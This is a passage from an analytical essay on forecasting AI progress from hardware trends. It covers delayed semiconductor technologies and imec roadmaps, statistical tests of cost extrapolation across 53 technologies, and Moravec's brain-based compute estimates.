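In all three cases, the forecasters looked about four years ahead, and Intel either made the forecast or helped pay for the work. Yet the errors ranged from zero to fourteen years. The most likely explanation is that some technologies required more changes to manufacturing than others. A factory could add a hafnium layer to its existing production line, while EUV required a new kind of machine and new suppliers for its light source, mirrors and masks. As a rule of thumb, a forecaster could allow more time for technologies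 that need more new equipment and suppliers, but three cases are too few to say how well this works.

Chips kept getting denser during the 14 years that EUV was late because chipmakers found ways to keep using their older machines. They put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, and split a single pattern over several exposures. These methods took more steps and cost more. Someone who had forecast transistor counts on the assumption that EUV would arrive in 2005 would have been much less wrong about the counts than about when EUV would arrive.

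### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms about a nanometre across. Electrons travel through it with little resistance, and it's thin enough for a gate to control it well. Researchers at Delft and at IBM made transistors from single nanotubes in 1998, a year before the hafnium results. In 2013 a Stanford group built a simple computer from 178 nanotube transistors. The next year IBM said it wanted the technology ready to replace silicon soon after 2020. By 2019 a team at MIT had a working processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. Commercial processors had billions of transistors by then, and nanotubes still haven't replaced silicon.

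The main difficulty has been purity. About a third of nanotubes form as metallic ones that cannot be switched off, so manufacturers have to remove almost all of these. They also have to lay the rest down in dense, parallel rows. The technology looked closer to production than it was because no law of physics rules out either step and individual nanotube transistors have worked well since the early days.

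Other channel materials have also failed to reach production when expected. In 2005 Intel and the British company QinetiQ showed a transistor with a channel of indium antimonide, which Intel thought might suit processors in the second half of the 2010s, but processors of that period still used silicon. In 2001 nobody could have told from laboratory results alone that hafnium, but not nanotubes, would be in every leading processor within about a decade.

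### Atom-thin transistors on full-size wafers

The leading candidates to replace the silicon channel are now crystals that form sheets a few atoms thick, such as molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide. A single layer is about 0.7 nanometres thick, and electrons should move through it about as easily as through a thicker piece. A very short channel made from one of these materials could therefore switch off properly without losing too much current when on.

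Laboratories have made good transistors from these materials for years, but mostly on samples a few centimetres across. In June 2026 imec reported that, working with the chipmaker TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV machines, it had built n-type and p-type transistors together on the 300-millimetre wafers that factories use. The gates were 50 nanometres apart, centre to centre, and the shortest channels were 28 nanometres long, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML, TSMC and imec bring industry-ready 2D-material transistors closer* (2026). In the most advanced silicon chips now in production, the gates are about 48 nanometres apart.

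Contact resistance, the resistance where the metal wiring meets the channel, had made this spacing difficult. In silicon, engineers lower it by adding many foreign atoms, called dopants, next to the contact. In a sheet a few atoms thick, replacing even one atom disturbs the current, so researchers made the contacts large instead, which took up space. The team reversed the usual order by making the contacts first. They filled trenches in the wafer with tungsten, laid the atom-thin sheet on top and built the gate over it. With the gates 50 nanometres apart and a 28-nanometre channel, only about 22 nanometres are left for the contact.

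On the wafer, 94 percent of the transistors worked, meaning they carried at least 100,000 times as much current when on as when off. That is impressive for research but far below what a processor needs. If failures are independent, a circuit of 30 such transistors has about a 16 percent chance of having no faults. For a chip with a billion transistors to have an even chance of having no faults, the failure rate would have to fall from 6 in 100 to less than 1 in a billion. Spare circuits relax this requirement for memory, where a chip can switch out a bad row, but they help much less in logic.

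Manufacturers face other obstacles besides yield. In January 2025 imec listed contacts, doping and combining n-type and p-type transistors as the most critical problems. The 2026 result is progress on contacts and on combining the two types, but they still need different materials, whereas silicon works for both. The size and direction of the crystal grains also vary across a wafer, so neighbouring transistors behave differently. Manufacturers would probably grow the sheets on another surface, such as sapphire, because growing them in place usually takes about 1,000 °C. Moving the sheets to the chip adds steps, which raise the cost and can lower the yield.

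imec therefore plans to use the materials first where little depends on them, for instance as switches that turn off the power to idle parts of a chip. If the factories learn to handle them there, the materials could move into the main processor later.

### Stacked transistors

Another way to fit more transistors on a chip is to stack them. The complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) places the n-type transistor of a pair above the p-type one, so the pair takes up less of the chip's surface. Its channels are still silicon, shaped into thin horizontal sheets that the gate surrounds. The newest production chips already use this design, called a nanosheet transistor, but with the transistors side by side.

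Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) describes the 2015 ITRS roadmap's forecast that shrinking transistors would no longer be economical by 2021, and that manufacturers would then layer them vertically. The forecast was broadly right about the move toward stacking, but transistors have continued to shrink a little since 2021, and no chipmaker yet sells processors built from stacked transistors (CFETs).

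The hardest part of a CFET to build is the lower transistor, which lies under the upper one. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* reports reaching it from the back of the wafer. An extra insulating layer beneath the lower transistor cut the resistance of the path into it from 1,753 to 378 ohm-micrometres and increased its current fivefold. The share of lower transistors that survived manufacture rose from 45 to 85 percent. These results came from a test structure, and the 85 percent yield is further from that of a working processor than the 94 percent for atom-thin materials. TSMC has built a test circuit from about 1,000 CFETs, according to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026).

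Chipmakers also have a financial reason to wait. A new type of transistor requires expensive tools and brings new risks, so they want to know that it will last for several nodes. imec researchers simulated this in *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*. The benefit of CFETs is mostly in density. In the simulations, the first generation needed further improvement just to match the speed of today's nanosheets, and each later generation needed more changes to maintain it.

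*New '3D' Computer Chips Could Extend Moore's Law, Study Shows* (Nield, 2026) describes a different approach from a team at the University of Illinois. Making silicon transistors normally requires about 1,000 °C, which would ruin any finished layer below. The team did the hot steps in advance on very thin, flexible silicon membranes, then applied the membranes to the chip at less than 200 °C. They built three layers with working logic and memory, and report a high yield. However, the transistors need more voltage than usual. For example, 20 percent more voltage at the same clock speed would increase switching power by 44 percent, and a stack is already harder to cool than a flat chip.

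Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip stacks blocks of logic instead of individual transistors, which raises its density by 53.5 percent, according to *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 快科技. The chip was on sale while CFETs were still in the laboratory, so a forecaster who counted only CFETs would have missed that increase.

### imec's changing dates

imec publishes a roadmap of future nodes every year or so. Its nodes now have names in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A14 stands for 1.4 nanometres and A2 for 0.2, though nothing on the chip has that size. The dates have moved considerably in four years:

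| Published | A7 node | First CFETs | A2 node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2030 | About 2032 | By 2036 |
| February 2023 | Not given | Not given | 2036 |
| May to July 2026 | About 2033 | About 2033 | About 2041 |
| Another 2026 schedule | 2034 | 2034 | 2043 |
| November 2026 | Not given | 2036 | Not given |

The 2022 dates come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*. The 2023 date comes from imec itself, which then expected a new node every two to two and a half years. The table's mid-2026 schedule combines 快科技 for the middle of the roadmap with Always Be Curious for the end. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* gives the other 2026 schedule.

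In 2022, CFETs were expected in ten years. They were still ten years away in November 2026, when imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, put their commercial use in 2036. The expected date for the A2 node, where atom-thin channels are supposed to take over, has slipped even faster, from 13 years away in early 2023 to 15 years away in May 2026.

Part of this may be because the dates refer to different stages. Mujtaba notes that the years in his schedule mark the end of development, while Vandenameele was talking about commercial use. Production would therefore start some time after 2034, closer to Vandenameele's 2036. A change of definition is less likely to explain the difference between the A2 dates of 2036 and 2041, because both come from imec's main roadmap.

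Forecasts of nearer dates have slipped less. The 2022 roadmap had nanosheet transistors arriving in 2024, and TSMC's arrived in 2025. In 2023, imec expected High-NA machines, a more precise type of EUV machine, to be ready for volume production in 2025 or 2026. In the 2026 roadmap, they arrive with the A14 node in 2028. Intel had a commercial machine running by December 2025, so the delay is in putting the machines to use in volume production.

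Developers also disagree with one another. IBM showed a stacked design in June 2026 and said production could begin in five years at the earliest, or about 2031, which is five years before Vandenameele's date. 快科技 found no company that had announced a production schedule for CFETs. In September, about seven years before the A7 node is due, imec still expected CFETs from that node onward but also described two alternatives for it. Chipmakers might develop nanosheets further, or split a chip into stacked layers with a different type of transistor in each.

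### How much density is at stake by 2036

Missed dates affect an AI forecast only in proportion to what the new transistors would have added, which can be estimated from imec's own figures. Designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks of a fixed height. A cell's width depends mainly on the distance between gates, so multiplying that distance by the cell's height gives a rough measure of the area each function needs.

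| Node | Year | Distance between gates (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

The sizes for N2 are from Always Be Curious and the rest are from TrendForce; the last column is calculated from them. Even if everything arrives on time, logic density grows only 3.2-fold in twelve years, doubling about every seven years. If it doubled every two years, it would grow 64-fold. Nearly all the gain comes from shorter cells, because the distance between gates hardly changes after 2030.

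imec was more optimistic in 2020. Sri Samavedam, who ran its transistor research, expected density to roughly follow Moore's law for another eight to ten years, according to EIS's *Imec sees five semiconductor trends for the 20s decade* (2020). On the 2026 figures, density will grow by about 1.2 times between 2026 and 2028, when Moore's law would require a doubling.

If every new transistor on the list failed, progress would be delayed by months, which weakens the argument that changing materials make AI impossible to forecast. With logic stuck at the density of N2, chips in 2036 would be 2.4 times less dense than planned. Published estimates of price-performance growth imply a gain of 14-fold to 58-fold over the decade, so the remaining 6-fold to 25-fold has to come from chip design, packaging, larger production runs and lower margins. With effective compute growing 10x a year, losing the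 2.4-fold density gain would delay progress by less than five months. If algorithms were the only source of growth left, at 2.7x a year, the delay would be about ten months.

Those figures are probably too low. Better transistors also use less energy for each operation, and AI chips are limited by heat, so a failure to deliver them would do more harm than the loss of density alone, though how much more is hard to say. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* reports that operating voltages have stayed at about 0.7 volts or above. This suggests that energy savings won't come as easily as they did under Dennard's rules. On the other hand, density is worth less to buyers if each transistor costs more. A High-NA machine costs about $400 million, and nobody knows yet what a wafer of CFETs will cost.

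If transistors supply as little of the growth as this calculation implies, the steady-trend forecast of 1.3x to 1.5x a year depends on other sources supplying the rest for another ten years. The materials roadmap contains no evidence about whether they can.

### How much warning the laboratory gives

Research on a new manufacturing technology can start a decade before anyone uses it, and it often starts much earlier. This should help forecasters, because any technology that reaches factories in the next ten years is probably in a laboratory now. The three completed cases are a small test of this.

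A forecaster looking ten years ahead in 2001 could have listed hafnium insulators, fin transistors and EUV, since all three had produced laboratory results by 1999. The list would also have included carbon nanotubes, with no sign that they would be the one to fail. Based on the companies' own dates, the forecaster would have expected EUV first, in 2005, and hafnium insulators and fin transistors by 2007, but EUV came last, eight years after fin transistors.

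A 1997 list of candidate materials would have missed hafnium, which had its first results two years later and was in volume production by 2007. But researchers were already testing other insulators in 1997, such as the oxides of tantalum and titanium, so a well-informed forecaster could have predicted that silicon dioxide would be replaced, though not by what. That is usually enough for an AI forecast, because any material that fixes the current leakage will do.

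Laboratory results also give forecasters some protection against a new material arriving sooner than expected. A material not yet made into a transistor is unlikely to be in most AI chips by 2036, since even hafnium took eight years, although it fitted into existing factories. A sudden hundredfold jump in density within the decade is therefore very unlikely. Over ten years, new materials are a smaller source of forecasting error than the history of missed dates suggests, though the hardware-limits view is right that the dates themselves are unreliable.

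The list is almost useless for a thirty-year forecast, because in 1985 no laboratory had shown any of the three changes. A forecaster who ignored materials and extended the trend in transistor counts would still have done fairly well. Intel's 386 processor had 275,000 transistors in 1985, and doubling that every two years gives 9 billion in 2015. That forecast was nearly exact for Oracle's largest server processor of 2015, which had about 10 billion transistors, and four to five years early for a common Intel laptop chip, which had 1.9 billion.

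Forecasters looking past 2036 can't use the same shortcut with transistor density. Imec, which plans the next nodes, now expects density to double about every seven years, and it has postponed even that. If AI chips keep improving at their recent pace into the 2040s, the growth will come mostly from something other than denser transistors, or from a better transistor that isn't on imec's roadmap.

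## Extrapolation tested on 53 technologies

If denser transistors supply little of the next decade's growth in price-performance, anyone who extends the trend is assuming that growth will continue without knowing where the gains will come from. Moore's law, the usual evidence for this method, is a single success and doesn't show how often such trends hold. Two statistical studies co-authored by J. Doyne Farmer tested the method on dozens of technologies, from transistors to beer, by forecasting each technology's cost from its own past and measuring how far off the forecasts were.

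### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with yearly unit costs for 66 technologies, mostly from a database built at the Santa Fe Institute. They kept the 53 whose cost had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Of these, 39 are chemicals and metals, such as ethylene and aluminium. Only four are hardware: transistors, hard drives, laser diodes and DRAM, the chips used as a computer's main memory.

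They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

Drift is the average yearly change, and it is negative when costs fall. Volatility, written K, is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, which measures how widely they scatter around the drift. Because the model uses natural logarithms, a drift of −0.10 means costs fall about 10 percent a year at any price level.

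Most earlier researchers had instead fitted a straight line through the logarithms, which gives a different forecast after a bad year. Suppose a cost has fallen by 10 percent a year and then stays flat for a year because of a shortage. Someone using the fitted line expects the cost to fall by nearly 20 percent the next year and return to the line, while someone using the random walk expects it to fall by another 10 percent from its current level, without making up for the lost year. Shocks therefore accumulate in the random walk, and forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they go, even when the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

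Farmer and Lafond forecast costs by extending the latest cost at its average rate of change over the recent past. They used no information about materials, factories or physics, so this is a direct test of the steady-trend view.

### The hindcasts

In a hindcast, the forecaster pretends to be at a past date and predicts outcomes that are already known. Farmer and Lafond took six consecutive years of a technology's costs, which give five yearly changes, and calculated the drift and volatility from those changes alone. They forecast every later year in the series, then moved the window forward by a year and started again. This gave 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. Six years is very little data for a 20-year forecast, but a short window allowed many more tests.

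Farmer and Lafond couldn't pool the raw errors, because a 10 percent miss after one year would be a good forecast for DRAM (volatility 0.38) and a terrible one for milk (volatility 0.02). So they divided each error by the technology's own volatility and by a factor for how far ahead the forecast looked. If every technology follows the same kind of random walk, the rescaled errors should all fall on one bell-shaped curve, a Student t-distribution. The errors did fall on that curve after one adjustment to the model. They also simulated thousands of artificial datasets of the same shape, and the real errors strayed from the curve no more than chance would explain.

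Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast. The long-range evidence is also limited. Judging by the lengths of the series, only nine of the 53 can test a 20-year forecast, and only two of those, transistors and DRAM, concern computing. American milk, with 79 years of data, supplies about a fifth of all the forecasts. Giving each technology equal weight didn't change the overall result, but most of the technologies tested have little in common with chips.

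### How wide the range gets

The model gives a formula for the error in the logarithm of cost:

variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the past data. The τ term comes from future shocks, which add up year by year and can't be removed by collecting more past data. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m noisy changes is typically off by K/√m, and the forecaster repeats that error every year, so after τ years it has grown to τK/√m. The two terms are equal when τ = m, and the drift term is larger for longer forecasts.

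For a technology with a volatility of 0.2 and 20 years of data, the bracket ten years ahead is 10 + 100/20 = 15, so the variance is 0.04 × 15 = 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.775. A 95 percent range extends 2.09 standard deviations either way, slightly more than the usual 1.96 because the forecaster must also estimate the volatility. This is 1.62 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 5. If the technology is forecast to improve 1.5x a year, the forecast for the decade is a 58-fold improvement, with a range from about 11-fold to 290-fold.

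The adjustment that Farmer and Lafond had to make was for correlation between one year and the next. A year of unusually fast progress tends to come before another, so shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent. They let a share θ of each year's shock carry over into the following year. For long forecasts with plenty of data, the variance then grows by a factor of about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), as Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, show. Farmer and Lafond's value of θ, 0.63, nearly doubles the variance. The table uses their full formula for the corrected columns and converts each factor into years of growth at 1.5x a year:

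| Years ahead | 95% range, simple formula | In years of growth | 95% range, corrected | In years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Factor of 2.8 either way | 2.6 | Factor of 3.9 either way | 3.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 14 | 6.5 | 36 | 8.8 |

The correction is less solid than the rest of the method. When Farmer and Lafond averaged the correlations they measured in the individual series, they got a θ of only 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. They chose 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones. The model therefore predicted how the errors would grow with the forecast horizon and how they would be distributed, but not how large they would be overall. With that one fitted number, it matched more than 6,000 forecasts across 20 horizons. Some of the correlation may also come from the data, because averaging prices over a calendar year creates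 correlation even when the underlying shocks are independent.

These ranges are much wider than the spread among published estimates of hardware progress, which differ only about fourfold over a decade. Those estimates all describe the past rate. Even if we knew that rate was exactly 1.5x, shocks in the next ten years would still make the forecast uncertain.

### The range for transistors

Farmer and Lafond's series for the cost of a transistor covers 38 years, with a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. A drift of −0.50 means that a dollar bought about 1.65 times as many transistors each year. With 37 yearly changes, the same calculation gives:

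| Years ahead | Expected gain | 95% range, simple formula | 95% range, corrected | Corrected, in years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | Factor of 3.2 either way | Factor of 4.6 either way | 3.0 |
| 10 | 150-fold | 5.7 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 15 | 39 | 7.3 |

Ten years ahead, the corrected range runs from about 14 to 1,500 times as many transistors per dollar. Even the low end is a large improvement, so under the model progress is almost certain, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about 100. DRAM had a similar drift, −0.45, but its price fluctuates more. Its corrected ten-year range extends a factor of 41 above and below the central forecast, equivalent to about eight years of progress in each direction.

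Technologies that improve quickly are usually volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship, which give a volatility of about 0.26 to 0.33 for a technology that improves by 1.5x a year. The 0.2 in the worked example is therefore probably too low for AI chips. With 20 years of data, the higher values would widen the corrected ten-year range to a factor of between 18 and 35.

A 35-fold error equals nearly nine years of progress in price-performance alone. But effective compute, which also counts spending and better algorithms, has been growing at about 10x a year, and at that rate the error shifts the forecast date by about a year and a half. If investment levelled off and growth fell to 4x a year, the shift would be about two and a half years. Hardware would then be a serious source of error in an AI forecast, but it would not make forecasting pointless.

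Volatility is different from unpredictability, though proponents of the hardware-limits view often treat them as the same. DRAM prices jump around, but a forecaster who has measured how much they jump can calculate how wide a range must be to contain the outcome 95 percent of the time. High volatility makes that range wider and therefore less useful, but not wrong. The range is wrong only if the process itself changes, for instance if the drift shifts permanently.

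### Progress by time or by production

Farmer had worked on the earlier study too. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. They wanted to know what drives the fall in cost. In their general version of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of what anyone does. In Wright's law, named after the engineer Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft costs in 1936, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

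cost = B × (total units ever made)^−w

where B and w are constants for each technology. An exponent w of about 0.33 means that each doubling cuts the cost by around 20 percent. People usually explain this as learning by doing, since a manufacturer who has made more units has had more chances to find improvements. Another of the formulas tied cost to the current year's output alone, so that all progress came from economies of scale.

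Wright's law narrowly produced the best forecasts. The formula based on yearly output did worse at short range. A formula combining Wright's law with a time trend fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. The differences among the remaining five formulas were about a tenth as large as the differences among technologies. Nagy and colleagues also found steady exponential improvement in beer and gas pipelines, though it was slower than in computing. Bill Gates had said such improvement was rare outside computing.

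They summarise the growth of error as about 2.5 percent a year, but this figure applies to the square root of the error in the base-10 logarithm. Using the middle of their fitted values, a typical forecast is off by about 10 percent after one year, by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of about 3 after twenty. These are typical errors, not 95 percent bounds, and most of the technologies change far more slowly than chips. The most accurate forecasts were for products such as beer, sodium and aluminium.

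Moore's and Wright's laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate, costs that fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling also fall by a fixed percentage each year. For transistors, Lafond and colleagues estimate that the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.58 a year while the logarithm of cost fell by 0.50. Dividing 0.50 by 0.58 gives an exponent of 0.86, close to the 0.85 they measured directly. In their test on 51 technologies, Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than extrapolating over time, even with the true future production figures.

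Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. With the transistor figures above, ten more years of normal growth in production would make transistors about 140 times cheaper under Wright's law. If yearly output stopped growing, they would become only about five times cheaper, because each doubling of total production would take longer than the last. If spending levelled off instead, they would become about 35 times cheaper, because falling prices would let buyers purchase more units with the same money. Under Moore's law, neither change would affect the forecast.

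AI investment can't keep growing at its recent pace. If increased production causes costs to fall, as Wright's law implies, the slowdown in spending would also slow hardware improvement, and forecasters who treat the two as separate factors would be too optimistic. The database contains too few technologies whose production stopped growing exponentially to settle whether this is true. Lafond and colleagues also stress that nobody has established that production causes the fall in cost. Falling prices also raise demand, so some of the causation probably runs the other way.

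To use Wright's law, forecasters must also decide what counts as the same technology. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, show how much this can matter for young technologies. They modelled the cost of electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water. Manufacturers build several kinds in several parts of the world, and experience making one kind may or may not help with the others. Different plausible assumptions about this led to widely different cost paths. A forecast for transistors with atom-thin channels would face the same problem, since nobody knows how much of the industry's experience with silicon would carry over.

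### Technologies that survived

When the 2013 study came out, the economist William Nordhaus objected that such laws could work only for technologies that survive. "History is written only about the victors," he said in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*. Technologies that fail in the market rarely leave long price records, so they don't enter the data, a problem called survivor bias. Carbon nanotube transistors, for example, never had a market price to record.

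Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies that had shown no significant improvement over the whole series, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster partway through one of those series could not have known that it would be excluded. The 53 hindcasts therefore test extrapolation only on technologies that kept improving, which is an easier task than a real forecaster faces.

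Another weakness is that many of the chemical series come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they stop just before the oil shock of 1973, which raised the price of the raw materials for many of these products. A few more years of data would have been a much harsher test. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same dataset, write that it probably has "a strong sample bias".

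In later work, Farmer and others accept that the improving technologies are a minority. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly flat for the vast majority of technologies, while the costs of a few, including transistors, optical fibres and solar panels, have fallen exponentially for decades. They argue that forecasters can predict the costs of these few without knowing which innovations will lower them, which is essentially the steady-trend view.

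Survivor bias distorts a forecast of which new technology will succeed more than a forecast about a technology with a long record of improvement. Computing has such a record, so a forecaster doesn't need to know how many of its rivals failed early. But computing could still stop improving, and a dataset from which researchers have removed the technologies that stalled can't give a fair estimate of how often that happens.

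Solar power is the method's best-known success, and it shows the opposite risk. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine teams of energy modellers for how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6 percent a year and none exceeded 6 percent, but costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. Many of the models included a cost floor, and costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors. A 2010 forecast by Farmer and a co-author, based on Wright's law, came much closer. Like the modellers' floors, the hardware-limits view overrides a measured trend with a judgement about where progress must end.

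However, solar is famous because it did so well. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Assuming steady improvement would have made those forecasts worse. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a broader comparison of experts and formulas on six energy technologies, in which both predicted smaller cost reductions than occurred. Extrapolation can therefore miss in either direction, and a few striking cases are not enough to show which is more common.

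### Permanent changes in the trend

A more serious objection for AI forecasts is that the random walk has a constant drift, so shocks can push the cost up or down, but the average rate of progress never changes. Under this model, a permanent slowdown like the one that ended the growth in clock speeds could only be an improbable run of bad luck.

Farmer and Lafond reply that real data contain such breaks. They found several clear examples in the 53 series and left them in, so the observed errors already include the effects of breaks. Those errors grew with distance no faster than the formula allows, whereas common, large breaks would have made them grow faster. Forecasts also improved as the researchers lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, about as much as a constant drift would predict. If breaks were common and large, the older data would have been misleading because it would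 describe a rate that no longer applied.

This is good evidence that breaks don't ruin extrapolation on average, but weaker evidence about any particular technology. There are also signs that the drift is not quite constant. Lafond and colleagues found that the best value for the correlation between years changed with the length of the window and of the forecast, which they took as a sign that the model was partly wrong or that its parameters were shifting. The large value of θ that Farmer and Lafond needed could partly reflect real changes in the rate of progress.

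Based on the drift and volatility of transistor costs, and with the correction for correlation included, the chance that a transistor would be no cheaper after ten years is less than one in ten thousand. Yet by Constantin's account, the cost stopped falling in 2011. If so, the technology with perhaps the best record in the dataset went through a change that was practically impossible under the model. A forecast range wide enough to allow for it would have been useless, because the problem was a change in the trend rather than the size of the shocks.

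This is a better argument for hardware limits than any list of delayed materials, because it concerns a price rather than one engineering measure and affected a trend that had lasted for decades. But price-performance kept rising. As with clock speed, forecasting correctly depended on choosing the broader quantity, and the error formula doesn't show which quantity to choose.

Later tests on chips don't settle how likely another break is. The 2024 review describes one in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell inside their predicted range, but four years is too short to test a long-range forecast. A break can also be a speedup. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so a fixed rate is a reasonable approximation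 only over shorter ones.

A cautious forecaster could use the formula for ordinary scatter and add a separate probability that the drift will change. The studies don't provide that probability. To estimate it, researchers would need to include technologies that stalled and follow them long enough to see whether they recovered.

### Cost and capability

Both datasets consist almost entirely of costs. Cost is a crude measure even of hardware, because the product changes over time. A modern transistor is faster and uses less energy than one from the 1970s, and televisions at the end of the series are better than those at the start. Farmer and Lafond argue that such flaws should make forecasting harder, so that cleaner data would give smaller errors. That seems right for random flaws, but cleaner data on price per unit would still leave out other things buyers want.

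AI forecasters usually use forecasts of computing to predict capability, because they want to know what a system will be able to do. That step needs its own error range, and there is no set of past cases like the 53 technologies from which to estimate it.

Farmer's more recent work extends from cost to adoption, though not yet to capability. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, studied how 120 mature technologies spread, from canals to mobile phones. Adoption tends to follow an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. In hindcasts that began when a technology had reached only 5 percent of its eventual spread, their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead. Unlike the random walk, an S-curve accounts for the eventual slowdown, and the researchers say it could be used to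 forecast the spread of AI, among other technologies.

The new study shares some of the old limits. It still has survivor bias, because mature technologies are by definition ones that succeeded, and the number of people using AI differs from what AI can do. The forecast ranges are also wide. For electricity from solar panels in 2050, the 90 percent range is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, with a central estimate of 85.

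Most of this evidence also comes from one group of researchers. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews their decade of work on cost trends. Their papers reuse much of the same data, so they confirm one another less strongly than independent studies would. INET Oxford, where Farmer and Lafond work, now has a programme to study how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve. It will have far less historical data than the transistor series provided, and it will first have to find a unit of capability that stays the same from year to year.

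## Dates for human-level AI computed from hardware trends

To turn a computing trend into a date for human-level AI, a forecaster must also estimate how much computing such an AI needs. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Ajeya Cotra all based that estimate on biology, mainly the human brain, and then calculated when the hardware would become affordable. Enough time has passed to check their hardware forecasts against real chips and see which of their other assumptions were wrong.

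### Moravec and the retina

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing speed from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because biologists understand it unusually well and robot vision programs do a similar job. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he calculated that the retina checks about a million points for edges and motion ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes 1 million × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

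Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

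Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain grew tenfold with each new method. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls starting in the 1970s with a trillion operations a second, based on a count of the brain's switching operations. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up an estimate for the retina by number of neurons and got 10 trillion. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion.

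In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. This was a projection about hardware, and he seems to have expected machines to surpass people in every important way only by the 2030s, but some later writers describe it as a prediction of human-level AI in 2010. In 1998 he raised the required speed tenfold, to 100 trillion operations a second, and expected computers that fast to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. The date changed little because computing costs had fallen faster than he had expected.

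The hardware Moravec forecast arrived on time or early. By 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. In January 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that does about 105 trillion operations a second at standard precision. It cost $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. This comparison favors Moravec, because the price excludes the rest of the computer and the card reaches that speed only on work it can do in parallel. Even so, he predicted the right decade 27 years in advance.

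Moravec did this despite picking the wrong components. Engineers had warned in the mid-1970s, and again in 1996, that chip progress was about to end. He replied that solutions had been waiting in laboratories the first time and would be again. His candidates for the next round were single-electron transistors and quantum dots, which had the potential for more than a thousand times the density of 1998 chips. Neither has replaced the ordinary transistor, but computing power kept growing anyway, as one would expect from the steady-trend view.

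Moravec's forecast failed because it assumed that intelligence would follow from hardware. Supercomputers passed his 1988 estimate of the brain's speed by 2004, but nobody knew how to make one think like a person. He had a partial excuse, because he doubted anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one human. He expected AI research to wait until the hardware was cheap, but developers now spend far more than $20 million on a single training run.

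### Kurzweil's accelerating trend

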